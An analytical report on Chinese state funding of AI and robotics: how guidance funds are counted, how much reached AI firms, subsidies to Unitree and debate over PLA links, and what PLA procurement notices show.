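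Local governments want their money to create local jobs and industries, so they attach a reinvestment rule. If a state fund puts ¥1 billion into a sub-fund in the eastern city of Ningbo, the manager must invest at least ¥1.2 billion in Ningbo companies, even if there are better prospects in Shanghai. In 2019 the requirement was ¥1.5 billion. The southern city of Foshan also lets managers who invest 150 per cent of the state's contribution locally keep up to 40 per cent of any profit above a set return, and those who exceed 200 per cent can keep half.

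Many investors also require a buyback clause. If a start-up misses a target, such as a deadline for listing on a stock exchange, it must buy back the investor's shares with interest. Leia Wang (2026), in *Why China’s AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*, reports that more than 80 per cent of Chinese venture capital and private equity deals contain such a clause, and that about two-thirds of the time the founder is personally liable. DiPippo and colleagues cite research showing that more than half of local guidance funds used these clauses, and call the resulting investments disguised loans. A state fund manager in Shenzhen told Li and Ban that the firm had filed claims against several companies that failed to list on time, because "we don't want to lose state money".

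The funds are also short-lived. They typically run for six or seven years, while many technology companies need 12 to 15 years to mature. Comparable public funds in Europe and South Korea run for 10 to 12 years. The Chinese funds are shorter partly because officials change posts every few years and want results before they move. A start-up may therefore have to go public or repay its investors long before its technology is ready.

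Counting a mother fund, its regional funds and their sub-funds separately would count the same yuan up to three times. Adding fund investments to grants also overstates what the state has given away, because the state gets shares in return for its investments. If a start-up buys those shares back with interest, the state recovers its money, and the subsidy is only what the start-up saved compared with a commercial investor's terms.

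The central government knows about most of these problems. The General Office of the State Council encourages local governments to reduce or drop reinvestment requirements, and tells them not to judge a fund by its losses on one project or in one year. In January 2026 four central ministries and agencies added annual reviews of what the funds invest in, with penalties such as cuts to managers' fees. DiPippo and colleagues think it is too early to know whether the reforms are improving investment, and note that local governments carried out earlier reforms unevenly.

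### Targets, commitments and investments

The national totals in circulation range from ¥4.5 trillion to ¥13 trillion, mainly because they measure different stages of fundraising.

DiPippo and colleagues write that commitments to guidance funds exceeded ¥13 trillion by 2025 and that the funds had invested roughly half of it. They cite Li and Ban, whose main text describes the ¥13 trillion as the funds' target, as does Caixin Global (2025). The "half" comes from comparing ¥6.61 trillion of confirmed contributions in 2022 with a target of ¥12.84 trillion, so it measures the money committed to the funds, not the amount they have invested. The confusion is understandable, since a footnote in Li and Ban's paper calls the ¥13 trillion "accumulated capital".

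Wang's figure of ¥7.7 trillion is the total registered capital of 2,178 funds at the end of 2024. Registered capital is the amount a fund's owners have formally committed to pay, though they may not have paid it yet. The total includes funds for public-private infrastructure projects, which have little to do with technology policy. Without those funds, commitments come to ¥6.44 trillion against a target of ¥10.39 trillion.

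CSET found that by early 2020 guidance funds had raised less than half their target. Yang (2025), in *2025年国办1号文聚焦政府投资基金 擘画行业高质量发展蓝图*, quotes an estimate that the funds had about ¥4.5 trillion under management in mid-2024. That is well below the amount committed, perhaps because backers had not paid all they had promised, or because the estimate covers fewer funds.

| Source | Date | Funds | Target | Committed, raised or managed |
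|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSET | Early 2020 | 1,741 | ¥11 trillion | ¥4.76 trillion raised |
| Wei and colleagues | End of 2021 | 1,849 | ¥10.18 trillion | Not given |
| Li and Ban | 2022 | Not given | ¥12.84 trillion | ¥6.61 trillion committed |
| Yang | Mid-2024 | Over 2,000 | ¥12.19 trillion (end of 2023) | ¥4.5 trillion managed |
| Li and Ban | August 2024 | 2,126 | ¥13 trillion | Not given |
| Wang, all funds | End of 2024 | 2,178 | Not given | ¥7.7 trillion committed |
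| Wang, without infrastructure partnerships | End of 2024 | 2,023 | ¥10.39 trillion | ¥6.44 trillion committed |

Wei and colleagues counted 1,849 individual guidance funds as of 2021, using the database of Zero2IPO, a Chinese research firm that tracks venture capital. Only 480 of them, or 26 per cent, had reached their target size, and 61 per cent were still raising money. Just 633, or 34 per cent, had made at least one investment in a company or another fund.

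These are shares of the number of funds, not of the money. A few large funds that quickly raised their full targets could hold much of the capital, which could explain why only a quarter of funds met their targets while the funds as a whole raised nearly half of their combined target. The database also misses some investments, so more than a third of the funds may have been active.

Wei and colleagues interviewed five people in Beijing, including executives at investment firms that work with the funds, to find out why so many funds stalled. Interviewees said the best private investors can raise money without the government and dislike its conditions, while weaker firms accept the conditions but struggle to attract other backers. Rich coastal provinces can supply up to 70 per cent of a fund's target, while some others can supply only 10 per cent. Many places also have few promising companies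 to invest in. Five interviews are a small sample, but the database shows the same regional pattern.

Politics adds to the problem, because officials get credit for announcing a large fund and may have left before anyone asks what became of it. In 2016 the city of Guiyang, in the poor southwestern province of Guizhou, set up a big-data fund with a state-backed insurance fund. The insurance fund was to provide ¥20 billion to ¥30 billion over two years, and the city hoped to attract ¥100 billion to ¥150 billion in all. The provincial leader behind the plan moved to another post in 2017. By 2021 the database showed no investments by the big-data fund.

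### How much reached AI companies

*Government as Venture Capitalists in AI*, by Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024), is the most detailed study of where the money went. They started with 1,863 government funds, which had put 73 per cent of their investment into other funds. To find the final recipients, they used company registration records to trace shareholdings through up to four layers, until they reached a business that makes goods or sells services. They linked more than 90 per cent of the money to such businesses.

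They report that government funds invested $912 billion in the decade to mid-2023 and that 23 per cent of government fund investment went to AI firms. Multiplying the two gives about $210 billion. But they also report that the funds invested $184 billion in AI firms between 2000 and 2023, which is less money over a longer period.

The most likely explanation is that not all of the $912 billion was invested. The introduction describes it as "invested", but the data section calls the same sum the funds' "total capital". At about ¥7.25 to the dollar it equals ¥6.6 trillion, almost exactly the confirmed contributions that Li and Ban report for 2022. The $184 billion is 23 per cent of $800 billion, which is in turn 88 per cent of the $912 billion. So $800 billion is probably the amount the researchers could trace to companies, and the rest is money that they could not trace or that the funds had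 not yet invested. Beraja and colleagues do not state this, but it fits all their numbers. The $184 billion is therefore the better figure for investment in AI.

Beraja and colleagues defined AI companies broadly, counting any company whose registered business description contained a term such as "artificial intelligence", "big data", "robotics" or "automation". About 1.4 million Chinese companies qualified, most of which probably don't develop AI. Only 9,623 of them received money from government funds. A summary by Stanford researchers, SCCEI's *Government Venture Capital and AI Development in China*, mistakenly reports that all 1.4 million did.

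The long-run average of less than $8 billion a year understates recent investment, which grew steadily from 2015. If the funds had invested all $184 billion between 2015 and 2023, the average would be about $20 billion a year, so the true average for those years lies between these two figures.

Government funds backed AI heavily, but only slightly more heavily than profit-seeking investors did. They put 23 per cent of their money into AI firms, compared with 21 per cent for private venture funds in China by the same definition. The private investors may have been following the state's lead.

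### The three national funds

Cash subsidies have fallen from their 2022 peak, and Beijing now relies more on investment funds. DiPippo and colleagues describe this as a shift from spending money to investing it. New funds therefore partly replace older kinds of support.

*How Beijing became China’s biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) reports that state-linked investors supplied more than 90 per cent of the capital committed to Chinese private equity in 2025, up from just under 79 per cent in 2021. That share could have risen even if the state invested less, because other investors were pulling out. The trade site Laoyaoba cites an industry report that puts total commitments by institutions in 2024 at ¥1.27 trillion, about 60 per cent of the 2020 level.

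Three national funds attract most of the attention abroad.

The oldest and largest fund is the National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, which invests in chips and is usually called the Big Fund. The finance ministry and the state-owned China Development Bank provided most of its initial money. It raised ¥139 billion in 2014, about ¥200 billion in 2019 and ¥344 billion in 2024, nearly $100 billion in total. The first round beat its ¥120 billion target, and Wei and colleagues report a return of 125 per cent over five years, though a high return on shares doesn't show how much closer China came to making the most advanced chips. The fund helped build up SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, and the memory maker YMTC. But in 2022 investigators accused senior managers of steering billions to favoured firms and embezzling state money.

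The National AI Industry Investment Fund is much smaller, at ¥60 billion ($8.2 billion). It invests in young companies across the industry, from computing and data to robots and self-driving cars. Two ministries set it up in January 2025, days after the United States tightened its chip export controls, and Wang presents the fund as part of China's response. However, part of the money came from the Big Fund's 2024 round, so at least that part was available before the new controls. Adding the full ¥60 billion to the Big Fund's total would therefore count some money twice.

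The newest fund is a national venture capital guidance fund, which began operating in December 2025. The government is providing ¥100 billion and hopes other investors will bring the total to ¥1 trillion, according to Zhu (2025) in *China Launches CNY1 Trillion Venture Capital Guidance Fund to Back Hard Technology*. The government raised its share by selling very long-term treasury bonds, according to Zongyuan Zoe Liu in *China's Economic Grand Strategy*. The central fund invests in three regional funds, around Beijing, Shanghai and the cities near Hong Kong. These invest in sub-funds that back companies. The fund launched with 49 sub-funds and 27 investment projects.

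News reports soon gave the target as the fund's size. Xinhua's *China ramps up financial support for tech innovation* (2026) describes a fund "with an estimated total scale of 1 trillion yuan" and does not mention the government's ¥100 billion. According to Wang, the three regional funds each have registered capital of about ¥30 billion to ¥47 billion, which adds up to at most ¥141 billion, or about a seventh of the target.

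#### What ¥1 trillion comes to in a year

The national venture fund will run for 20 years. Spread evenly over that period, ¥1 trillion comes to ¥50 billion ($7 billion) a year, and the finance ministry's ¥100 billion comes to ¥5 billion ($0.7 billion).

The fund's managers will invest during the first ten years and sell their stakes during the second ten, so spreading the money evenly over all twenty years is a little misleading. Averaged over the ten investing years, the yearly amounts double to ¥100 billion and ¥10 billion.

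That money has to cover chips, quantum technology, biomedicine, brain-computer interfaces, aerospace and AI. If the fund meets its target and AI receives 23 per cent, the share that Beraja and colleagues found for government funds in the past, AI companies would get ¥23 billion ($3.3 billion) a year. The finance ministry would provide ¥2.3 billion ($0.3 billion) of that. The total from public sources would fall between these two figures, because local governments, state companies and state banks are likely to provide much of the other ¥900 billion.

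Figures for all guidance funds suggest a similar scale. The funds committed ¥229.9 billion in 2024, 44 per cent more than the year before, according to Laoyaoba. If 23 per cent of that was for AI, the AI commitments were about ¥53 billion, or a little over $7 billion.

### Comparison with American private investment

American companies are spending far more on AI than Chinese guidance funds. Even if the national venture fund reached its full target and invested only in AI, its yearly investment would be about 2 per cent of the $650 billion that four American companies have announced for 2026. Chinese government funds invested $184 billion in AI companies over 24 years, which equals about 15 weeks of the four companies' announced spending.

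But the American companies are mostly paying for data centres and chips, while guidance funds take stakes in other firms, many of them young. A fairer comparison would set the funds against American venture capital for AI start-ups, and the $650 billion against what Alibaba, ByteDance and other Chinese technology companies spend on AI, together with the state's data-centre programme. That Chinese spending is also well below the American figure, but much closer to it than guidance funds are.

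The comparison also sets one channel of Chinese public support against US private spending. It leaves out Chinese tax breaks, cheap loans and private investment, as well as US public money. And it compares one year of announced spending with averages over ten years or more, although both countries' spending is changing fast.

The amount of state money invested may also understate its influence. Beraja and colleagues found 4,115 AI firms with both government and private backing, and in about 71 per cent of those they examined, the government invested first. Private investors were more likely to follow when a government fund had invested directly than when state money had come through another fund. This suggests that they took the government's choice as a sign that the company was a good bet or would enjoy official favour, though it doesn't prove that they would otherwise have stayed away.

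Counting only public money, the two countries are more evenly matched in chips. The Big Fund's three rounds total nearly twice the $52.7 billion that the US CHIPS and Science Act provided for semiconductors. Wang cautions that the two are hard to compare because the American law offers grants and tax credits, while the Chinese fund buys shares and is only one part of China's support for the industry. The Chinese money has also been raised over a decade.

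Some other comparisons make the Chinese total look larger than it is. Wang compares the ¥7.7 trillion, committed over two decades and across every industry, with the yearly budget of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and notes that it would fund the agency for two centuries. Beraja and colleagues say the funds invest about as much each year as the United States spends on all its industrial policies. Their calculation uses the $912 billion, so it probably counts some uninvested capital as investment.

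### Efficient mobilisation or waste?

Foreign commentators on Chinese industrial policy tend to see either a state that can direct huge sums into any technology it chooses or officials wasting money on copycat projects. The evidence on guidance funds supports both views.

The best evidence for the first view comes from Beraja and colleagues, who measured a company's strength by the number of software products it had made. Government funds chose weaker companies than private funds did. Before investment, privately backed firms had made about three times as much software as government-backed ones. By the end of 2023, however, the government-backed firms had increased their output by around 500 per cent, growing faster than the privately backed ones. Such growth would be surprising if officials were simply giving money to friends.

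Fast percentage growth is easier from a low starting point, and the privately backed firms still produced more software in total. A count of products does not measure their quality. The study also cannot separate the effect of the money from the funds' skill in choosing firms that would have grown anyway.

Li and Ban reviewed other economic studies and judged the funds a "good enough" solution to the problem of financing innovation. One study found that companies with government venture backing filed 14.9 per cent more patent applications than those with other venture backing. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Chinese officials have long set targets for patents, and a company that depends on the state has a reason to file more.

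The evidence of waste is more direct. Wei and colleagues counted idle funds, and some companies collapsed after taking state money. DiPippo and colleagues give the example of Wuhan Hongxin Semiconductor, a chip company that received large investments under political pressure despite being unqualified. They also blame the reinvestment rules for duplication, since each city has to back its own chip plant or electric car maker instead of the best one in the country. In AI, Wang reports that many data centres built since 2023 have stood idle or run at 20 to 30 per cent of capacity, and that developers have scrapped more than 100 projects.

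Wang argues that both views are right, and that the waste is part of how the policy works. When Beijing names a priority, local governments and private investors rush to invest in it. Too many companies then make nearly the same product and cut their prices. Most of them fail and their investors lose money, but the low prices spread the technology through the economy and let the survivors win customers abroad.

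Wang compares Chinese AI to the country's electric car industry. About 500 electric car ventures appeared between 2015 and 2019 and roughly 400 later closed, yet in 2025 the Chinese carmaker BYD sold 2.26 million battery-electric cars to Tesla's 1.64 million. In AI, China had at least 130 large language models by mid-2023, and competition among them cut the price of using one by more than 90 per cent. By early 2026 Chinese models were overtaking American ones on some international platforms for developers.

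The argument treats a fund's returns and the industry's growth as separate measures of success, which makes sense of evidence that otherwise seems contradictory. A fund can lose money on most of its investments while the industry grows. The argument also explains why Beijing has complained about duplicated projects for years without stopping them.

It is less convincing on how much of the growth came from the funds. Electric car makers also had tax breaks, subsidies and easy access to production licences. The AI price war involved Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own money. RAND credits private companies with most of the growth of Chinese AI so far. Prices might have fallen nearly as far without the guidance funds.

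Some of the evidence for a bubble is also weak. Wang notes that Chinese financiers cite the closure of roughly 80,000 AI companies in two years. That is under 6 per cent of the 1.4 million that Beraja and colleagues counted under their broad definition, a share that would not be unusual for young companies in any industry.

The funds have wasted money. Many of the companies they backed have grown quickly, but it is much less certain that the funds caused this growth. Beraja and colleagues, whose findings are the most favourable to the funds, say more evidence is needed to show that the innovation was worth the cost, or that the money would not have achieved more as grants or other support.

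## Robotics subsidies and the link to the military

China supports its robotics companies with grants, tax relief and state investment, and the PLA has shown off armed robot dogs made by one of them, Unitree. The published evidence supports the claim that the PLA can get robots that the state helped companies to develop, but not the stronger claim, made by some American analysts and officials, that the state's support is part of a military effort. Nobody has published a subsidy rule that requires a robotics company to work for the military, or a count of the robots the PLA has bought.

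### Policy since 2023

In November 2023 China's industry ministry published guidelines that called humanoid robots a "disruptive product", like computers, smartphones and electric cars. It wanted companies to mass-produce them by 2025, and two or three of those companies to have global influence. It wants a "safe and reliable" supply chain by 2027. The ministry has not published an assessment of its 2025 targets, according to *Policy Support for Robotics Firms Shows Defense Integration*, a 2026 article by Sun and Nye for the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research institute. It did, however, count more than 140 Chinese humanoid makers by the end of 2025.

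Cities soon offered money of their own. Reuters (2025) reported that Wuhan would pay robot makers and their suppliers up to ¥5 million for reaching sales and purchasing targets, and give them free offices. A city fund in Beijing offered up to ¥30 million to companies building their first products. Shanghai gave the start-up AgiBot a rent-free site where 200 people operated about 100 robots to produce training data.

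Embodied AI first appeared in the central government's annual work report in 2025, and the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 makes it a priority.

The stated reasons for subsidising robotics are mostly economic. *Embodied AI*, a 2026 study by the German research institute MERICS, cites a growing labour shortage, rising wages and a wish to keep whole industries inside China. The government also wants to double the ratio of robots to factory workers by 2030. But MERICS includes military power among the benefits Chinese policymakers expect from embodied AI, and thinks companies may find it increasingly hard to avoid ties to the armed forces or the police.

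China has an ageing population and an enormous factory sector, so it would have good reason to subsidise robots even if it had no military use for them. The subsidies are therefore poor evidence of military intent, though the civilian reasons don't rule it out.

### Investment in robotics companies

Chinese embodied AI start-ups raised about ¥50 billion in 610 funding rounds in the first nine months of 2025, according to Wang. Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026) reports ¥93.5 billion from 322 deals in the first half of 2026, based on ITJuzi data.

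These figures almost certainly come from different counts, so the apparent rise in the average deal, from about ¥80 million to ¥290 million, may not be real. Yicai reports that the number of deals more than doubled in a year, so ITJuzi must have counted no more than 160 in the first half of 2025. Start-ups would have needed at least 450 more in three months to reach Wang's figure of 610 by the end of September. Wang's figure probably covers more types of company. Comparing ITJuzi's figures with each other is safer, and by that measure investment rose about fivefold in a year.

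Neither total separates state from private money, but Yicai names the most active investors. The National AI Industry Investment Fund has backed the robot makers Galbot and Deep Robotics, and local state investors have backed at least 12 companies. Among private investors, the venture capital firm HongShan joined 20 funding rounds in the first half of 2026, GL Ventures joined 18, and the delivery company Meituan and its affiliates backed seven companies.

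Private investors were very active, but a count of deals doesn't show who supplied most of the money. The label "private" can also be misleading. State-linked investors now supply most of the new capital in Chinese private equity, so a private firm may be investing government money.

### The $20 billion and $26 billion figures

Two much larger figures look like totals for state spending on robotics, but both are mainly about money that governments have announced.

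Reuters reported in May 2025 that official announcements showed more than $20 billion "allocated to the sector over the past year". The $26 billion figure comes from the bank Morgan Stanley. PYMNTS's *China Looks to Become Leader in Humanoid Robots Sector*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that Chinese cities had set up investment funds of more than $26 billion for the industry since late 2024. The periods overlap, so adding the two figures would probably count some of the same funds twice.

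Local funds probably also make up much of the Reuters figure. A month earlier, *Local Governments Commit Over 70 Billion Yuan to Humanoid Robotics* (zhangxinyue, 2025) had put the new local state-backed funds at more than ¥70 billion ($9.7 billion).

The biggest of these funds also cover other industries. Beijing has a ¥100 billion ($14 billion) fund that will run for 15 years and covers "future industries, including AI and robotics", according to the Hangzhou government's *Humanoid robot industry thrives in China* (2025). If Morgan Stanley counted it, that fund makes up more than half of the $26 billion. Over its life, it averages less than $1 billion a year for all the industries it covers. Shenzhen's ¥10 billion fund is for both AI and robotics. Funds for humanoids alone are far smaller. Wuhan's is ¥1 billion, according to Zhou's *China's Wuhan Sets Up USD139 Million Humanoid Robot Fund*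 (2025), and one in Beijing's Yizhuang district is ¥300 million.

Companies also received much less in the same period. The Star's *Beyond dancing and somersaults, humanoid robots in China aim higher* (2025) cites ITJuzi figures showing that humanoid companies raised ¥5.89 billion in 2024 and another ¥6.1 billion by late May 2025. That is about $1.7 billion in 17 months from state and private investors combined, less than a tenth of the $20 billion. The total excludes grants, tax relief and free premises, but these would have to be worth about $18 billion to close the gap.

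State purchases of robots were smaller still. Reuters reviewed hundreds of tender documents and found that state bodies bought ¥214 million ($30 million) of humanoid robots and related technology in 2024, up from ¥4.7 million in 2023.

### Who paid for Unitree

Unitree, founded in Hangzhou in 2016, sold more than 5,500 humanoids and 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025. Kharon, an American research firm, found a government document crediting emergency state funding with having "brought it back to life" when the company nearly collapsed in 2017.

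Larger investments came after the 2023 guidelines. According to Leia Wang, Unitree quickly raised nearly ¥1 billion from investors including Meituan and two state-backed investors, the China Internet Investment Fund and Shenzhen Capital Group. Robotics and technology funds from Beijing and Shanghai joined later, as did Tencent, Alibaba and the carmaker Geely. Yicai's *Unitree Prices Shanghai IPO, Valuing Chinese Robot Maker at USD9 Billion* reports that by the time Unitree sold shares to the public in 2026, its backers also included the investment arms of a state oil company, power grid and telecoms company.

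Unitree's state investors do not control the company through their shares. Meituan and its affiliates are the largest outside institutional shareholder, with 9.7 per cent, so each state fund holds less. The founder, Wang Xingxing, held 23.8 per cent of the shares but nearly 69 per cent of the votes when the company applied to list, according to the Hangzhou government's *Unitree Robotics files for IPO on Shanghai stock market* (2026).

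Unitree's share prospectus shows its subsidies unusually clearly. Unitree received ¥32 million in direct grants between 2022 and September 2025, less than 2 per cent of its revenue over that period. Tax relief was worth more, at ¥76 million in the first nine months of 2025, or between 6 and 7 per cent of revenue. Sun and Nye call these sums "merely the visible edge" of state support, and the sums do leave out state investment and any benefit from cheap credit or state-owned customers. But Unitree also has a large business outside China, with overseas customers providing 43.65 per cent of its main-business revenue in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026).

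American public money also contributed to Unitree's robots. The company based its most successful robot dogs on openly published research that the US Army had funded, according to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs*. Unitree did nothing improper in using the research. The case suggests that knowing who funded a robot's development is not enough to determine what the robot is for.

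### The Jamestown argument about Beijing

Sun and Nye make the most detailed case that support for robotics firms is tied to military-civil fusion. They start with a national ranking of small companies, in which a firm can rise from "innovative" to "specialized and sophisticated" and finally to "little giant", the rank Unitree holds. In Beijing, a little giant that makes humanoids can draw on more than a dozen kinds of support from the city's Bureau of Economy and Information Technology alone.

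| Tool | What it offers | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Little giant status | Tax relief, cheaper loans, an advantage in grant applications and priority in government purchasing | Mastering a technology that fills a gap in the supply chain |
| Computing vouchers | Up to half the cost of renting AI computing, with a limit of ¥30 million for some research institutions | Renting the computing |
| Loan subsidy | Up to ¥50 million a year towards interest, for three years | A strategic project worth over ¥1 billion |
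| Start-up grants | Up to ¥10 million, convertible into shares | Being at an early stage |
| "First trial, first use" awards | Up to ¥500,000 a product and ¥2 million a company | Trying out the robot at a demonstration site |

None of these conditions requires a company to accept military work, share its technology with the PLA or sell to it. Sun and Nye quote no such requirement from any other programme. They argue that China doesn't need one, because the support puts every company "within organizational reach of the defense apparatus".

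Three pieces of evidence have been offered for a link between China's robotics subsidies and its military. The director of the Beijing bureau also heads the city's defence industry office, and a deputy industry minister also runs the national defence industry agency. The industry ministry's standards committee for humanoid robots, set up in November 2025, has Unitree's founder as a vice-chairman and includes a defence conglomerate and military-linked universities. In early 2026, Beihang University, which does military research, bought humanoid robot parts for ¥209,000.

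The shared officials are the strongest evidence of the three. Someone who runs both offices knows which companies have useful technology and can introduce them to military buyers, but Sun and Nye give no example of this happening. The industry ministry also oversees phones and cars, so if its oversight made a company part of the defence industry, every phone maker would be included. The committee seat shows that Unitree's founder meets defence companies, and it could let the PLA's needs influence technical standards, but Sun and Nye cite no standard changed in this way.

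The Beihang purchase is weak evidence of a link to the military. Sun and Nye argue that its computing modules and 3D radar exceed what teaching normally requires and would suit defence research, but any advanced humanoid needs similar parts. The order included 29 motors, about enough for one robot, and cost less than the average Chinese humanoid, which MERICS prices at ¥300,000 to ¥500,000.

Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, goes further, claiming that Chinese incentives make militarisation "the default trajectory for every commercially successful firm in a strategic sector". His example is Unitree, but one company can't establish a default for an industry of more than 140 companies. Unitree's 364-page prospectus never mentions the military, and Sun writes that "the absence is itself the evidence". If silence about the military is evidence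 of military ties, no prospectus could count against his theory.

Sun identifies two obligations, but neither falls on robot makers. A 2017 directive required universities to do more defence research. The development bureau of the Hangzhou technology zone where Unitree operates has a mandate to coordinate military-civil fusion and bring civilian firms into military projects. This mandate gives local officials a reason to approach Unitree, but it does not show that they did, or that the company would lose its tax relief if it refused.

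### Robot dogs in tenders, exercises and the 2025 parade

In May 2025 the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) cited Unitree as an example of Chinese robot makers that threaten American security through "direct support" to the PLA. There is good evidence that the PLA has used Unitree's robots, but much less that the company supplied them.

McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, report reviewing military procurement documents in which PLA buyers asked for Unitree robot dogs. The documents show that the PLA wanted the product, but not that anyone delivered it or whether the seller would have been Unitree or a dealer. In November 2024 the PLA also asked for robot dogs that could scout in packs and clear explosives, and Reuters could not find out whether it got them.

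University purchases are better documented. Kharon found at least eight university customers of Unitree with licences for classified defence research or production. One of them, North University of China, said in 2022 that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". This is the clearest published link between a Unitree sale and weapons research. Most university purchases are harder to interpret. Tongji University, which has bid for PLA contracts, spent $1.15 million on Unitree products in 2025 and said they were for research and student training.

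Unitree says it does not sell to China's military, the NZ Herald reported in 2024. In August 2025 the company added that it "has always been a civilian robotics company" and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Both statements could be true even though soldiers have its robots, because its Go2 robot dog costs about $1,600 and is easy to buy. They are also hard to verify. Austin Wang, a RAND researcher, told Kharon that Chinese secrecy rules introduced in 2025 legally bar Unitree from disclosing what it knows about the military's use of its robots.

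The PLA has displayed the robots several times. In May 2024 it took two robot dogs to a joint exercise in Cambodia. The smaller weighed about 15 kilograms, could operate for two to four hours and sent back live video, according to Janes, a defence publisher. Kharon identified Unitree's B1 model in state television footage of the exercise. In April 2025 a PLA video showed a Go2, with its logo visible, firing a rifle from its back.

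Such footage proves that soldiers had the robot and could mount a gun on it, but not that the company helped them, since US Marines also fitted a rocket launcher to a Unitree robot for a test in 2023.

In a second investigation, Kharon traced the "robot wolves" in Beijing's September 2025 military parade to another company, Wuba Intelligent Technology, which is part of a state-owned defence group. It also found that a firm called Baweitong had signed a cooperation agreement with Wuba in February 2026 and released a firefighting robot dog with Unitree a month later. A shared business partner is only weak evidence that the wolves contain Unitree technology.

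Singleton, Burnham and colleagues (2026), in *China's War Wolves*, a paper for the Foundation for Defense of Democracies in Washington, argue that these machines are "not propaganda props". They describe the PLA testing robots that scout ahead of infantry, breach obstacles and carry supplies. They think such robots could matter in an invasion of Taiwan. Repeated tenders, exercises and training footage suggest a serious programme, but much of the evidence comes from Chinese state media. Singleton and colleagues identified laser sensors on the parade vehicles from pictures alone and could not confirm who made them. They also acknowledge that PLA budgets do not usually disclose spending on such programmes.

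*Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*, a study published by Shiv Nadar University in India, uses Chinese-language sources to argue that four-legged robots are present in all the major formations of the PLA command facing India. If so, the PLA has gone beyond displays and isolated trials. But each formation may have only a few robots, and their presence doesn't show how well they would work in combat.

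Nearly all the evidence on humanoids concerns research. Baptista, reporting for Reuters in September 2026, reviewed more than 100 procurement notices, studies, patents and other Chinese documents. The PLA sought to buy a humanoid in May 2025, and in June 2026 it budgeted about $300,000 for a system to collect training data. Baptista found no evidence of an armed humanoid in an operational unit. The US Army has a similar effort, a competition for "militarized humanoid capabilities" with up to $1.25 million for follow-on contracts.

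Reuters reported that the Pentagon listed Unitree as a Chinese military company in June 2026 on the grounds that it contributes to China's defence industry. The listing does not prove that Unitree has sold to the PLA. An earlier listing in February, which Kharon describes as brief, cited state support and links to military-civil fusion, according to Sun.

### Weak software, foreign chips and too many companies

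Chinese humanoid robots are still bad at most useful work. MERICS reports that they struggle with tasks such as fitting small parts, and that the founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, considers them "only half as efficient as humans" in factories. In videos of them dancing or kickboxing, they are usually following a preset routine or being controlled by a person. China made 12,800 humanoids in 2025, compared with 556,000 industrial robots, most of which are fixed machines that do a single job.

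The industry also depends on foreign technology. Most leading Chinese makers use chips or software from the American company Nvidia, including its Jetson modules, which process a robot's sensor data on board. Unitree reported in its prospectus that imports make up roughly 20 per cent of its purchases. Sunny Cheung, a Jamestown researcher, told Kharon that this figure understates the dependence because many Chinese-made parts rely on foreign components and machinery. German and Japanese companies supply 90 per cent of the special ball screws that robots need for precise movement, according to MERICS.

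These weaknesses limit factory robots more than some military ones, because a soldier can steer a robot by remote control. The state-owned arms maker Norinco offers such a system for its own humanoid. But Juo-Min Chou, a researcher at a Taiwanese defence institute, told Baptista that four-legged, tracked or wheeled robots would generally be cheaper than humanoids and easier to use in large numbers for scouting and carrying supplies. The investment boom in humanoids is therefore a poor measure of how fast the PLA is gaining useful robots.

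In November 2025 China's state planning agency warned of a bubble in humanoid robots (Fortune, 2025). It counted about 150 manufacturers, and one of its officials said that overcrowding could lead to overcapacity and less money for research. Demand also depends partly on the state. Humanoid orders exceeded ¥2 billion in 2025, and many came from state-owned companies (Fortune, 2026). Investors seem less worried than officials. Unitree's closing price on its first day of trading in August 2026 valued the company at ¥341.77 billion (China Daily, *Robotics boom fueling nation's tech ambitions*, 2026), or about 200 times its 2025 revenue.

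## What the Chinese military buys: tenders and contract awards

The PLA publishes thousands of notices about AI-related goods and services that it wants or has agreed to buy. In three large studies of these notices published since 2021, CSET researchers found that the PLA was trying out AI for a very wide range of jobs, mostly through small contracts. The suppliers they identified include the old state arms groups and hundreds of young companies. But nobody can tell from the notices how much the PLA spends on AI in total, or whether the things it orders work.

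### What a procurement notice proves

A single purchase can produce several documents. A PLA unit may announce that it intends to buy something, then publish a tender with specifications, a budget and a deadline. After choosing a supplier, it may publish an award notice, which names the winner and sometimes gives the price. If the unit considers only one supplier, it can publish a sole-source notice instead. Units also publish notices of changes or cancellations, which account for 2,845 of the 66,207 procurement notices from 2020 in one CSET collection.

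A tender shows that a unit wanted something, but not that any company could make it. An award notice is stronger evidence because it names the supplier that won the work. *Harnessed Lightning* (Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, 2021), the first of the three CSET studies, treats tenders as signs of demand and awards as signs of supply, but says only that the PLA "ostensibly received" what it ordered.

If a navy unit publishes a tender for sonar software and a university wins the contract for $200,000, researchers learn what the unit wanted, who agreed to supply it and at what price. The tender and the award don't show whether the university delivered the software, whether it can distinguish a submarine from a whale, or whether any ship carries it.

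### Separating AI from everything else

The PLA's notices cover all kinds of purchases, including toilet seats, so researchers first have to find the ones about AI. Fedasiuk and colleagues started with 18,354 public award notices from April to November 2020. They searched the titles for 14 terms, including "algorithm", "unmanned" and "intelligent", and got 523 matches. They checked each match and discarded 180. The Chinese word for "learning", for instance, had matched contracts for military education as well as machine learning. The remaining 343 contracts were 1.9 per cent of the total.

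For the notices from 2023 and 2024, McFaul and colleagues used a much longer list of keywords and also had an OpenAI language model, GPT-4.1-mini, judge each notice. They accepted the answer when the keywords and the model agreed; otherwise, a person read the document and decided. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) applied the same method to tenders.

| | Fedasiuk and colleagues | McFaul and colleagues | Probasco and colleagues |
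|---|---|---|---|
| Type of document | Award notices | Award notices | Tenders |
| Period | April to November 2020 | 2023 and 2024 | 2023 and 2024 |
| AI-related documents | 343 | 2,857 | More than 9,000 |
| Documents with a price | 205 | 2,090 | Not reported |
| Total of those prices | $49 million | $535.5 million | Not reported |
| Average price | $240,000 | $256,000 | Not reported |

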